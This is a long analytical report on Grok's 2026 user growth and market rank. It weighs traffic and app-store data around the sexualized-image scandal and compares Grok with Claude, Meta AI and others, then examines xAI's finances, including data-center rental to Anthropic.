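Daily visits grew fastest in November, the month Grok 4.1 was released. According to Aigazine, Similarweb also found that new users made up a larger share of visitors that month at Grok than at ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity. Both results are consistent with the new model having a modest effect. Grok was also attracting newcomers well before the scandal.

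### Images, videos and companion characters

xAI deliberately used sexual content to attract and keep users, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. Former employees said that Musk pressed for more popularity in 2025 and championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI changed its rules so that staff could train Grok on sexual material they had previously skipped, and it asked them to sign waivers about disturbing content. Its instructions for Ani told the character to act possessive and sexually interested.

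Business Insider described a similar set of features, including an avatar that undressed on command and a "spicy" setting for images and videos. These accounts are good evidence of what xAI wanted, but they don't show how many people came to Grok because of these features.

Grok's image tools produced an enormous amount of output, but the totals don't show how many people used them. TechBriefly (2026) reported that executives also claimed 50 million videos a day at the February staff meeting where xAI announced 6 billion images in 30 days. That many images could come from 4 million people making 50 a day, or from 60 million people making 100 each over the month.

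The same activity may explain why people open far more pages per visit on Grok's website than on ChatGPT's. People who look through many generated images could open a new page for each one. But long conversations or the site's design might also raise the number.

Image-making does not fully explain the growth, given the timing. Grok Imagine had existed for two months before growth resumed, and web visits fell in both months. Its version 1.0 came out on 1 February 2026, too late to affect January. Image editing on X did arrive at the right time, becoming available to everyone with an account in December.

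### The report on sexual use

In June 2026 several outlets repeated a claim that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. The claim came from an article by Grace Kay and Theo Wayt in The Information, a technology news site, and Gruber (2026) quoted its main passage. Two people who had recently worked at xAI made the estimate, which covers pornographic images and videos, sexual role-play and other adult material.

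Kay and Wayt also found that many of the most popular posts on forums for Grok users were pornographic. Herald Business adds that Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude images, apparently because it was cheaper than the general model. Engadget's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) repeats the estimate, but none of these articles provides a second measurement.

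Former employees are well placed to know what people asked Grok for, and the estimate fits the Post's account of xAI's strategy. But "traffic" could mean requests, sessions or computing work. If two people make 40 sexual images each and eight others ask five ordinary questions each, sexual images account for 80 of the 120 requests, or 67%, but come from only 20% of the users.

The estimate also dates from June, five months after January. Apptopia found in July that casual users were leaving Grok while frequent users stayed. If frequent users made more sexual content than casual users, that content's share of traffic would have risen without any increase in demand. The "well over half" figure therefore can't be projected back to January, and it isn't evidence that most people used Grok for sexual content.

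Some customers clearly wanted fewer limits. In *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored*, Novak (2026) published complaints about Grok that Gizmodo had obtained from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The title quotes one complaint, and another mentions a "mass cancellation". People who write to a regulator are not typical users, so these complaints can't show how common the demand was.

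### What the male audience can show

Men make up 82% of Grok's weekly app users, but this is weaker evidence that sexual content drives its growth than people often assume. Claude has no comparable sexual companions, yet men were 77.8% of its users, according to Apptopia figures reported by Kantrowitz. Men were only about half of ChatGPT's users and 45% of Gemini's.

Grok's audience also didn't become noticeably more male in January. If it had grown by 30% and every newcomer had been a man, the male share would have risen from 82% to 86%. Apptopia still put the share at 82% in February and noted that it had been falling. The proportion of men therefore seems to have been about the same among newcomers as among existing users, which is compatible with a wave of interest in sexual images but isn't evidence of one.

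The web audience also looks different. SeoProfy, a marketing firm, put men at about 60% of visitors to Grok's website. Different methods may explain some of the gap, but the 82% figure covers only Grok's app users in the US.

### The app sped up in January and the website did not

The argument that the scandal helped Grok relies mostly on app data. Apptopia estimated that daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, while Grok's share of US daily app users rose by about three percentage points. Kantrowitz wrote that the two "lined up", but the download figures are almost certainly worldwide, while the share covers only the US. The share is also a monthly average, so it can't show whether use rose before or after the news broke.

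Other firms confirm the jump in downloads. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that Sensor Tower's estimate of average daily downloads was 72% higher on 1–19 January than in the same period of December. Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that Grok rose from 44th to fourth place in Apple's app store after 26 December, and from 62nd to 13th in Google's. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* ranked it ninth on Apple's store for January as a whole, with about 7 million downloads. Grok had not been in the monthly top ten before.

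Similarweb's app estimates are especially useful because readers can compare them with its web data. The December and January growth rates come from Aigazine.

| Measure, worldwide | Growth in December | Growth in January |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to Grok's website | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| Monthly app users | 13.8% | 29% |
| App downloads | 11.7% | 43% |

The table shows that user growth doubled and download growth almost quadrupled in January, which contradicts the Aigazine article's description of a steady climb rather than a sudden burst. At December's growth rate, the app would have had about 53.5 million monthly users in January instead of just over 60 million. The difference of about 7 million is a rough estimate of January's extra users, whatever the cause.

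The surge in downloads may have been short. The reported increase was 72% over the first 19 days of January and 43% over the whole month. If Sensor Tower and Similarweb were measuring the same downloads, and December's were fairly even, downloads in the last 12 days would have been back at about December's level. A brief surge would fit either curiosity about a news story or a feature that people tried once.

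Grok's web visits look like the strongest evidence against an effect from the scandal. Their monthly growth hardly changed, and Mordi reported steady daily traffic through January with no early spike. Mordi also reported faster growth that month for Gemini (19.2%) and Claude (17.5%), which a scandal at Grok can't explain.

Comparing Grok with a rival doesn't show how the scandal affected its traffic, because the answer depends on which rival is used. Between December and January, ChatGPT's web growth rose by 9.3 percentage points, from -5.6% to 3.7%. Grok's rose by only 0.1 points, so compared with ChatGPT it seems to have done worse than expected. Gemini's growth fell by 9.2 points, from 28.4% to 19.2%, so compared with Gemini, Grok seems to have done better than expected.

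### The surge in new visitors

A count of visits also doesn't show how many visitors are new. Salis reported in Aigazine, using Similarweb data, that new users made up 53.79% of visitors to Grok's website in January, their first majority since March 2025. The number of new users had risen 74.83% since December.

Similarweb counts a visitor as "new" if they have not visited a site for at least three months, even if they have used it before. Someone who tried Grok in July and didn't return until January would count as new.

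The two percentages are compatible with the steady growth in visits. Suppose 100 people visited in December, 40 of them new. If the number of new visitors rose by 74.83% to about 70 and the other 60 people all came back, there would be 130 visitors in January, 54% of them new. The audience would have grown by 30%, close to the app's 29%, while visits grew by 15.8%. If the returning visitors came as often as before, the additional people came about half as often as the average visitor did in December.

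That example assumes a December share of 40%, which Salis doesn't give, but it shows why the steady web growth is weaker evidence than it first appears. An unusual number of people may have visited Grok's website in January and seldom returned. A later Aigazine article put the share of new visitors at 42.8%, down from a majority in January.

### Other changes at the start of January

Even a sudden rise in new users could have causes other than the scandal, most obviously the time of year. AI use typically recovers after the winter holidays, and PPC Land reported that total traffic to AI tools peaked higher in early January than in earlier months. The holidays also make 26 December a poor starting point for comparing app store ranks, since many people install games and other apps on new phones at Christmas.

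X's new editing feature is harder to rule out as a cause, because it arrived in the same week as the scandal. Download counts don't show whether people who downloaded Grok that week wanted to edit harmless pictures, undress someone in a photo, or see a tool that many people were discussing.

Other news was also drawing people to X. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. On 6 January, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, according to the New York Times article that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published among its hearing documents. Musk credited Grok's rise in the app stores to its "up-to-the-second information". That explanation served his interests, but it could be partly true during a major news event.

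TechBriefly reported that X had also marketed its subscriptions over the holidays, and some of those subscriptions include Grok. Grok was already growing before any of this. Blacker (2026) reported a 40% rise in engagement with the app during the second half of 2025.

X's restrictions don't offer a clean test of why Grok grew, because they didn't cover Grok's own app or website and may even have sent people there. Social Media Today linked the restrictions to a later fall in downloads, which the data firm AppMagic estimated at more than 20 million in January and 8.3 million in April. A fall spread over three months is weak evidence about the effect of a change made in the second week of January. Daily visits to the website rose by 5% in February, and Similarweb still put the app at 13.9 million daily users in March, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge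 ahead* (2026).

### "Despite the scandal" and "because of it"

No firm can measure whether Grok grew because of the scandal or despite it, since both claims compare January with a January in which the scandal never happened. The first claim implies that Grok would have had fewer users without the scandal, and the second that the scandal drove people away or at least slowed growth.

Both effects could also have occurred. Suppose Grok's app would have had 55 million users in January without the scandal, and the scandal attracted 8 million people and put off 3 million, for a total of 60 million. Someone who saw only that total could not tell this case from one in which the scandal had no effect and a New Year recovery brought 5 million people.

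There is little sign that many people left. The best available comparison is X, where most of the images appeared. Threads, Meta's rival to X, had 141.5 million daily mobile users on 7 January against X's 125 million, but 9to5Mac (2026) attributed the lead mostly to a longer trend. It also noted more installations of Bluesky, another rival, which might indicate a small protest. Apptopia found that X's daily US audience reached a two-year high in the first quarter. The proportion of users leaving X rose to 20%, but it had risen in every quarter since early 2024.

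Apptopia estimated that Grok lost 36% of its US users in the first quarter of 2026, down from 45% in the second quarter of 2025. The lower loss rate makes a large boycott unlikely, but it doesn't show how long January's newcomers stayed, because it also covers people who had used Grok for months.

Grok's app gained users unusually fast in the month of the scandal, and the scandal is a plausible cause of some of that gain. It probably wasn't the main reason Grok reached third place on the web, where Grok had been growing strongly since October and moved up partly because DeepSeek declined.

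### Data that would settle the question

xAI could answer most of it from its own records. The most useful would be a count of what new users did first. If a large share of the people who joined in the first half of January began by uploading a photograph of a person, and few had done so in November, the editing feature would account for much of the surge. A breakdown of those requests would then separate sexualized images from ordinary edits.

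Retention data would show whether the newcomers kept using Grok. xAI, or an outside firm that tracks app use on a panel of phones, could calculate what share of the people who installed the app between 1 and 14 January still used it 30 and 90 days later, then do the same for people who installed it in November. If half of the November group remained after 90 days but only a fifth of the January group, the surge would have added far fewer lasting users than the January totals suggest.

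Daily download figures by country would help to separate the effect of the scandal from that of the holidays. New Year came everywhere at once, but news coverage, government blocks and X's limits on images varied by country. A rise in every country on 1 January would point to the holidays or the new feature. If downloads instead rose in each country only when its own media took up the story, that would be much better evidence that the scandal was bringing people to Grok.

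## Checking whether Grok kept third place

Grok lost third place within months. Claude passed it on the web in March 2026 and in US apps in April or May. In the latest figures that include Grok, its website was fifth in June, with 2.5% of visits to chatbot sites, and its US app was fifth at best in August.

Grok's share of the web market fell partly because its rivals grew. Its US app also lost many users, including more than a quarter of its daily users between April and June.

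### The web ranking from February to August

The table uses Similarweb's shares of worldwide visits. The Decoder reported the February shares, and its article *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* gives the next set of shares, which PPC Land dates to March. PPC Land also reported the shares for 26 May, and Webull's *Anthropic Claude Traffic Skyrockets 500% to Outpace Smaller AI Rivals* gives those for June. Daily News' *Similarweb* is a short news summary that covers only the three leaders in August.

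| Reading (2026) | Claude | DeepSeek | Grok | Grok's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3rd |
| March | 6.0% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 5th |
| 26 May | 8.9% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 5th |
| June | 9.2% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 5th |
| August | 9.3% | not given | not given | 4th at best |

Grok was third for February as a whole, but Claude overtook it in daily visits before the month ended. In August, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had 90.4% of visits. Grok would have needed almost all of the remaining 9.6% to match Claude.

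The Decoder and PPC Land published the same March reading with different figures for Grok. The Decoder gives Grok 3.44% and DeepSeek 3.74%, while PPC Land gives Grok 3.7% and DeepSeek 3.4%. Their figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude match, so one outlet almost certainly swapped the names. If The Decoder made the mistake, Grok was fourth in March and didn't drop to fifth until later in the spring.

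PPC Land also wrote that Claude gained 2.9 points in the single month before 26 May, but it measured that gain from 6.0%, a share the same article dates to three months earlier. Webull gives Claude 8.0% for March, probably because Claude was growing so fast that readings varied from week to week. Most of Claude's rise had therefore happened by the end of March.

### Lost visits and lost share

Similarweb's other figures show how much of the fall in Grok's share came from lost visits. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude's website had between 947 and 969 million visits each month from May to August. Grok's share was about a third of Claude's in May and just over a quarter in June. That implies about 300 million visits to Grok in May and 260 million in June, compared with 298.5 million in February.

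Grok's monthly total therefore hardly changed between February and May. But February is a shorter month, so Grok's daily average fell by about 9%, from 10.7 million to 9.7 million. Its share fell by 18% over the same period. Roughly half of that drop came from the lower daily average, and the rest came from growth in the overall total.

Grok's daily visits fell again in June, by about 11%. Some of that drop may be seasonal, because daily visits also fell by 8% between May and June 2025.

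Over a full year, Grok grew about as fast as the market. PPC Land reports that Grok's share was 2.8% in both May 2025 and May 2026, while its monthly visits rose from 178.6 million to about 300 million. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports similar growth for all generative AI sites, which had 70% more visits in the year to May 2026 than in the year before.

Starting with the March reading, Similarweb also counted Microsoft 365 Chat traffic in Copilot's share, The Decoder noted, and that share rose from 1.1% to 2.0%. The added traffic slightly lowers every other chatbot's share, Grok's by only about 0.03 points.

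### How much a small gap means

In February, 0.1 points separated third place from fourth, and another 0.1 separated fourth from fifth. Because the published shares are rounded, Grok's lead over Claude in the unrounded estimates could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.2 points.

The visit totals are more precise. Grok had 298.5 million visits and Claude had 290.3 million, so Grok led by 2.8%. If Similarweb missed 20% of Grok's visits and 23% of Claude's, Claude was actually third. Similarweb's errors for single sites are often much larger than that.

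DeepSeek's February figures are inconsistent. The Decoder reported 246.4 million visits, which is 2.8% of the total implied by the other sites' figures, but DeepSeek's share was given as 3.2%. DeepSeek may therefore have been further behind than its share suggests.

Claude's later lead over Grok is much more reliable than Grok's earlier lead over DeepSeek. For Grok to have matched Claude in May, Similarweb would have had to miss 69% of Grok's visits while counting all of Claude's. Claude's lead also appears in every reading from March to June, whereas Grok's lead over DeepSeek first appeared in mid-January and had disappeared by May at the latest.

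Dividing the gap between two chatbots by the smaller share shows how large the lead is. Grok's lead over Claude in February was about 3% of Claude's share, and Claude's lead over Grok in May was more than 200% of Grok's share. A gap of a few percent is best reported as a tie, so Grok and Claude shared third place in February, with DeepSeek close behind.

### The US app ranking

Apptopia's estimates of US daily app users show a similar pattern, but Grok kept third place for a month longer. Blacker supplied the figures for January to March and Claude's figure for May. The rest come from Apptopia's briefs of July, August and September.

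| Month (2026) | Claude | Meta AI | Grok | Grok's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | left out | 15.2% | 3rd |
| February | nearly 4% | left out | 15.3% | 3rd |
| March | 10% | left out | 13.5% | 3rd |
| May | about 17%, without Meta AI in the total | not stated | 10.6%, with Meta AI in the total | 4th or 5th |
| June | not stated | 15% | 8.7% | 5th |
| July | 16.6% | 18% | not stated | 5th at best |
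| August | 14.4% | 17.7% | not stated | 5th at best |

Grok's US share rose from 8% in September 2025 to a peak in February 2026. Its share outside the US was always much smaller. Blacker put Grok at 6% of daily app users worldwide in February, compared with 25% for Gemini.

We can safely infer that Grok was behind ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini and Claude in August. Its share was 8.7% in June, and its daily users did not increase again until August, when they rose by 1.9%. Grok could have matched Claude's 14.4% only if the whole market had shrunk by more than a third in two months.

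### How much of the fall came from adding Meta AI

Reversing the formula for adding an app to a comparison set removes the effect of Apptopia's decision to include Meta AI. Meta AI had a 15% share in June, so without it Grok's 8.7% share would have been 10.2% (8.7% divided by 0.85).

Grok's published share fell by 4.8 points between March and June, from 13.5% to 8.7%. About 3.3 points of that fall would have happened without Meta AI, and the other 1.5 came from adding Meta AI to the total. Grok ranked fifth in June. Without Meta AI it would have ranked fourth, still behind Claude.

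Grok did lose users, however. Apptopia estimated that Grok's US daily users fell by 28.2% between April and June, a figure that doesn't depend on which other apps are counted. Grok's share also fell from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June, and the total included Meta AI in both months.

Most of the loss came in June. Grok's share fell by 18% that month while the overall market was shrinking, so Grok must have lost at least 18% of its daily users. Similarweb's web data also imply a drop in June. Because the two firms use different methods and measure different kinds of use, their agreement makes it more likely that Grok did lose users then.

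Grok still had many more US app users than a year earlier. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* gives Similarweb's estimates that monthly US app users grew over the year by 117% for Grok, 349% for Claude and 435% for Meta AI. The yearly figure hides Grok's decline in the spring because Grok had grown so much before then.

Apptopia's shares for August don't match the changes in users it reported. It reported that Claude's daily users fell by 7.0% that month and the total by 3.9%. Those changes would lower Claude's share from 16.6% to 16.1%, but the published figure is 14.4%. Meta AI's share fell from 18% to 17.7% even though it gained users while the total fell, which is impossible if the total covers the same apps and estimates.

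The August total must therefore be about 7% larger than the July total. Apptopia may have revised its estimates or counted another product. Microsoft was merging its consumer Copilot app into its business one at the time, so the added product could be the merged app. Whatever the reason, lost users account for only about half a point of Claude's 2.2-point fall.

### What set off Claude's rise

Claude's app reached first place in Apple's US store on Saturday 28 February, during a public dispute between its developer, Anthropic, and the Pentagon. Blacker acknowledged that the app's rank and downloads rose faster as news of the dispute spread. But he attributed most of the rise to product improvements and advertising, because Claude had been climbing since late January.

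The web data suggest that Claude's growth began before its app reached the top of the store. Claude's website had 203 million visits in January and 290.3 million in February, an increase of 43% in a shorter month. The app reached the top on 28 February, the last day of the month, so its ranking can't explain much of the increase.

Claude's largest jump came afterwards. Blacker estimated that its daily US app users rose by 167% in March and that the app had 7.4 million downloads, nearly three times February's number. By April its website had 824 million visits. News coverage of the dispute may well have caused part of that jump, but the monthly figures can't separate the effect of the coverage from that of a better product.

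Advertising is a weak explanation for the growth of Claude's website. Rijo reports that paid traffic made up only 0.46% of visits. This doesn't refute Blacker, because the figure doesn't cover advertising for the app, but the website and the app grew at the same time and probably shared a cause.

Many of Claude's new users stayed. Rijo reports that the share of new visitors to Claude's website who were still using it after six months rose from 25% to 45%. The heaviest tenth of app users spent 139 minutes a day in the app in March, up from 98 in February. The rise surprised Blacker, who had written in November 2025 that Claude might no longer have a chance of becoming a mass consumer product.

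Claude then stopped growing too. Visits to its website leveled off after May, and its daily US app users had fallen 12.4% from their June peak by August. Downloads that month were 3.2 million, 57% below the March high. Claude kept third place on the web, but it was fourth among US apps in August, behind Meta AI.

### The push behind Meta AI

Meta AI's app gained a large audience after Meta released a new model, Muse Spark. The app jumped from 57th to fifth place in Apple's US store in one day, according to *Meta AI app climbs to No. 5 on the App Store*. Appfigures estimated 60.5 million downloads worldwide to date, including 25 million in 2026.

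Similarweb offers another explanation, that Meta puts its assistant inside apps that billions of people already use. But its growth figures for Meta AI count only users of the separate app, as The Next Web notes, so people who talk to Meta AI inside WhatsApp can't have raised those figures directly. Meta could have used WhatsApp and Instagram to promote the separate app, much as X promoted Grok, but the estimates don't show how many users came that way.

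In August, Meta AI passed Gemini to become the second largest chatbot app in the US, with 17.7% of daily users against 17.2%. Both were well ahead of Grok, but the gap between them was only 3% of Gemini's share, so their order is uncertain.

Meta AI's lead over Grok is smaller if we also consider time spent in the app. Apptopia estimated that Meta AI users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app in July, compared with 22 minutes for ChatGPT users. Grok users had averaged nearly 22 minutes in February. If they still did in the summer, the 8.7% of users who used Grok would have spent slightly more time in total than the 18% who used Meta AI.

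Many people also leave Meta AI soon after trying it. Its churn rate, the proportion of users lost over a period, reached 53% in August. But the Pew Research Center survey suggests that Meta AI's lead over Grok isn't just a result of the summer's downloads, because more US adults already used Meta AI than Grok in February.

### Which users left Grok

Apptopia concluded that the users leaving Grok were casual ones. It classed 57% of Grok's users as "high-frequency", the second-highest share among the major chatbots, and that share had grown as the number of daily users fell.

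This means that casual users left faster than frequent ones, though some frequent users may have left too. Suppose an app has 100 users, and 60 open it every day while the other 40 open it three days a month. On an average day it has 64 users, 60 frequent and 4 casual. If all 40 casual users left, daily users would fall by only 6%.

Grok's daily users fell by 28.2%. Some frequent users must have left or cut back as well, unless casual users opened the app far more often than in this example.

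Some Grok users were trying Claude. Blacker reported that the overlap between the two reached 11.1% in May, up 171% since January, which implies about 4.1% in January. Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude rose 164%, from 1.4% to 3.7%. Claude use grew at almost the same rate in both groups, so these figures are poor evidence that users were leaving Grok in particular.

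Apptopia also tested whether people used their chatbot less after downloading a rival. It compared their average daily time in the original app in the 30 days before and after the download. Grok users who downloaded Claude or ChatGPT spent more time in Grok afterward. Only ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude cut back on their original app, spending 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

The test averages time only over the days on which someone opens the app, so it can miss a fall in use. If someone went from using Grok for 10 minutes a day on 20 days to 15 minutes a day on two days, the test would show a 50% increase, although their total time had fallen from 200 minutes to 30. Someone who stopped using Grok altogether would drop out of the average. The result is therefore compatible with people leaving Grok for Claude.

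Part of Grok's decline also reflects a wider slump. Daily use of US chatbot apps, excluding Copilot, fell 13.9% between May and August, according to Apptopia. But Grok's decline began in March, when most of its rivals were still gaining users.

### The small recovery after Grok 4.6

xAI released a new model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August. Grok's US downloads rose by 16.6% that month to 1.9 million, its first increase since January, while downloads of the top eight apps together rose by only 1.4%. Its daily users rose by 1.9%, their first increase since February.

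Grok had about 270,000 more downloads in August than in July, but few of the extra downloads turned into regular use. By Apptopia's low counts, it had roughly a million daily users in the US, so a rise of 1.9% is about 20,000 people.

Average time per user fell by 13.5% in Grok's app, while it rose by 6.8% for the other chatbots. Grok had 1.9% more users, so total time in its app fell by about 12%. Either existing users cut back or lighter users replaced some of them, because adding newcomers can't fully explain the drop in the average. If 100 users became 102 and the two newcomers spent no time in the app, the average would fall by only 2%.

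The heaviest tenth of Grok's users also spent less time in the app for the third month in a row, though still more than the heaviest users of Claude, ChatGPT, Perplexity or Meta AI spent in those apps. Apptopia found that slightly more Claude users opened Grok after the release, but it found no such increase among ChatGPT users.

Even the downloads may not be due to Grok 4.6. xAI launched Grok Bot, its paid agent, on 11 August and advertised it heavily, according to Dong's article *个人Agent入口大战升级* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Monthly figures can't separate the effects of two releases one day apart.

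### Evidence from the autumn

In the October edition of *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) calls Claude the "clear #3", based on data for August. ChatGPT has about six times as many web visits as Claude in the ranking, which fits their August shares of 55.5% and 9.3%. Both sets of figures come from Similarweb, so their agreement confirms that the figures were reported correctly, but not that Similarweb's estimates are accurate. Claude also ranked third in Sensor Tower's count of monthly users worldwide, which American Bazaar reported.

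American Bazaar named Grok among the chatbots that people were moving to from ChatGPT. That no longer describes 2026 accurately, because Sensor Tower's own data showed Grok's monthly users falling in April and May.

Hall (2026) reported in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* that Muse, Meta's new agent app, reached first place among free iPhone apps in the US on 18 September. Muse is separate from the Meta AI app, and its place in the store reflects recent downloads, so it doesn't change the August ranking. Muse could draw users from any of the chatbots in later months.

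The most recent estimate of chatbot use is Graphite's, for September. EconoTimes reports that the six chatbots Graphite covered had 76 billion web and app sessions, 37% more than a year earlier. ChatGPT's five rivals had 14.65 billion of those sessions between them, but there is no separate figure for Grok, so its rank after August is unknown.

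## Judging what the users are worth to xAI

xAI earns far less from Grok's users than from renting out its data centers. In early 2026, Grok subscriptions were probably worth between $400 million and $1 billion a year, while the business that includes Grok lost $6.4 billion in 2025. That business made a profit in the third quarter of 2026, largely because it rented computing power to other AI companies, including Anthropic, whose chatbot had by then overtaken Grok.

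In the accounts, even a doubling of Grok's subscribers added very little revenue compared with what xAI was spending. That gives little support to Reuters' suggestion in February that Grok's gain in market share was a good sign for a company that was losing money.

### What the accounts include

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports results for an "AI segment" made up of Grok, X and the data centers. The segment had $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, of which $1.84 billion, or 58%, came from advertising on X. The other $1.36 billion combines revenue from Grok and X, and came from subscriptions to both, licenses to use X's data, and fees from businesses that use Grok through an API.

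The segment's revenue was only 8% higher than in 2023, the year xAI released the first Grok model. Subscriptions and data licensing had grown, but X's advertising revenue had fallen by almost $500 million.

The operating loss of $6.4 billion was four times the loss in 2024. Research and development spending, mainly on training Grok, rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion and accounted for most of the increase.

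More than half of the 2025 loss was depreciation and similar charges, which spread the price of an asset over the years a company expects to use it. If xAI buys servers for $100 million and expects them to last five years, it records a cost of $20 million a year. Most of the segment's capital spending, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, will therefore reduce profits in later years. Adding the loss to the capital spending would count some of the same equipment twice.

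The first quarter of 2026 is a direct test of Reuters' suggestion, because Grok's monthly users grew by 31% that quarter. Compared with a year earlier, the segment's revenue rose by $91 million to $818 million, but its operating loss grew by $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $177 million, while advertising revenue fell by $100 million. SpaceX blamed the advertising drop on a rebuild of its advertising system. The scandal over sexualized images happened in the same quarter, but the accounts don't show whether it drove advertisers away.

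### What subscribers pay

The $365 million figure in the filing is the increase in revenue from X and Grok subscriptions in 2025, not the year's total subscription revenue.

The yearly changes do set limits on the total. Subscription revenue also grew by $157 million in 2024, so it was at least $522 million in 2025. Data licensing revenue grew by $90 million in 2024 and $88 million in 2025, so it brought in at least $178 million that year. That leaves at most $1.18 billion of the $1.36 billion for X and Grok subscriptions together.

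Grok's part of that is harder to estimate, but two calculations give a plausible range for the 1.9 million people who had a Grok plan at the end of March (1.6% of its monthly users).

The lower estimate starts from the $17 million that Grok's app earned in December, according to Ariel. Grok had about 0.9 million subscribers at the time, so that is $19 a month per subscriber. The $17 million excludes website payments, so the true average may have been higher.

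The upper estimate uses SpaceX's accounts. Combined subscription revenue from X and Grok was $177 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Grok got its own subscription only in February 2025, so almost all of its subscription revenue in the 2026 quarter was new. Unless X's subscription revenue fell, Grok's can't have been much more than $177 million. Grok averaged about 1.4 million subscribers during the quarter, so it earned at most about $42 a month per subscriber.

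The table shows what 1.9 million subscribers would pay in a year at those rates. It also includes an assumed price of $10 a month and the price at which their payments would equal the segment's loss.

| Average payment per month | Yearly revenue | Share of 2025 operating loss | Share of 2025 capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (assumed) | $228 million | 4% | 2% |
| $19 (lower estimate) | $433 million | 7% | 3% |
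| $42 (upper estimate) | $958 million | 15% | 8% |
| $279 (equal to the loss) | $6.4 billion | 100% | 50% |

The average payment may have fallen by March, because some new subscribers probably chose the cheaper SuperGrok Lite plan. Even at the upper estimate, a year of Grok subscriptions would have paid for only 11 days of capital spending at the first quarter's pace.

Subscription revenue also has to be weighed against the cost of earning it. SpaceX attributed $412 million of extra infrastructure and cloud computing costs in 2025 to the growth in subscriber revenue, more than the $365 million of growth itself. In the first quarter of 2026, subscription revenue rose by $177 million from a year earlier, while the segment's cost of revenue, which includes running the services but not training the models, rose by only $5 million. That cost increase was small partly because of an unrelated $89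 million drop in charges for technology that xAI had finished writing off.

### Renting computing power to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to use part of xAI's data centers in and around Memphis. The yearly sum is more than four times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. One month's payment is also more than the upper estimate of a year's revenue from Grok subscriptions.

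Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia processors, along with storage and networking, which works out to roughly $3,850 a month per processor. At that price, Grok's subscribers paid enough to rent between 9,000 and 21,000 processors. If xAI needed more than that to run and improve Grok, and could have rented them out instead, it was giving up rent in the hope that Grok would earn more later.

The agreement runs until May 2029, but after the first three months, either company can end it with 90 days' notice. At any point after those three months, xAI can count on only about three more payments, or $3.75 billion.

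SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter included $14.1 billion in contracted sales. Anthropic's payments alone would total about $44 billion if its agreement ran its full term. SpaceX presumably left much of the later revenue out of the $14.1 billion because Anthropic could end the agreement early.

### From a loss to a profit

The table shows how the AI segment's results changed after rent payments began. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures.

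| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | −$6.36 billion | $12.73 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.82 billion | −$2.47 billion | $7.72 billion |
| Second quarter | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion | $15.83 billion |
| Third quarter | $7.56 billion | +$0.43 billion | $16.4 billion |

The segment's revenue in the second quarter was 247% higher than a year earlier, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That is an increase of about $1.8 billion. The cloud agreements supplied $1.6 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to SiliconANGLE. The rest of the segment, including X's advertising and all subscriptions, brought in about $960 million.

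Most of the rent came from one customer. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that an unnamed buyer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. That share is about $1.5 billion, which fits an agreement that began in May with two months at a reduced fee.

In the third quarter, the segment's revenue passed that of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) credits computing leases, reported deals with Anthropic and Google, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, and Grok. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion, half the segment's revenue. Without that money, and with the same costs, the segment would have lost about $3.3 billion instead of making $431 million.

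The third-quarter profit therefore doesn't show that Grok's popularity in January made money for xAI. Claude's growth may have helped xAI more, because Anthropic needed the computing power. The profit also leaves out most of the cost of current construction. Capital spending was still more than twice the segment's revenue and came to about $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

### Grok's part in the SpaceX share sale

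SpaceX bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, 78 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. That is about $2,800 for each of the 89 million people who used Grok's AI features at the end of 2025, but SpaceX was also buying X, the data centers and the staff.

The $250 billion is weak evidence of what outside buyers would have paid, because Musk controlled both companies. The reports of Grok's 15.2% or 17.8% market share cannot have influenced that figure, since they appeared after the deal.

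SpaceX emphasized AI heavily when it offered shares to the public in June. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* counted terms and found that 47% of the filing's business-specific language was about AI, one of SpaceX's three businesses. SpaceX also attributed 93% of its optimistic estimate of its market opportunity, or $26.5 trillion, to AI. Consumer subscriptions, which include paying for a chatbot, made up only $760 billion of that, about 3%, while software for businesses made up $22.7 trillion.

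The filing described Grok as a "truth-seeking" model whose direct access to about 350 million posts a day on X and Grok gave it an advantage rivals could not easily copy. The filing gave user counts only up to 31 March. Apptopia estimated that Grok lost more than a quarter of its daily US app users between April and June, so the latest count was already out of date when trading began on 12 June.

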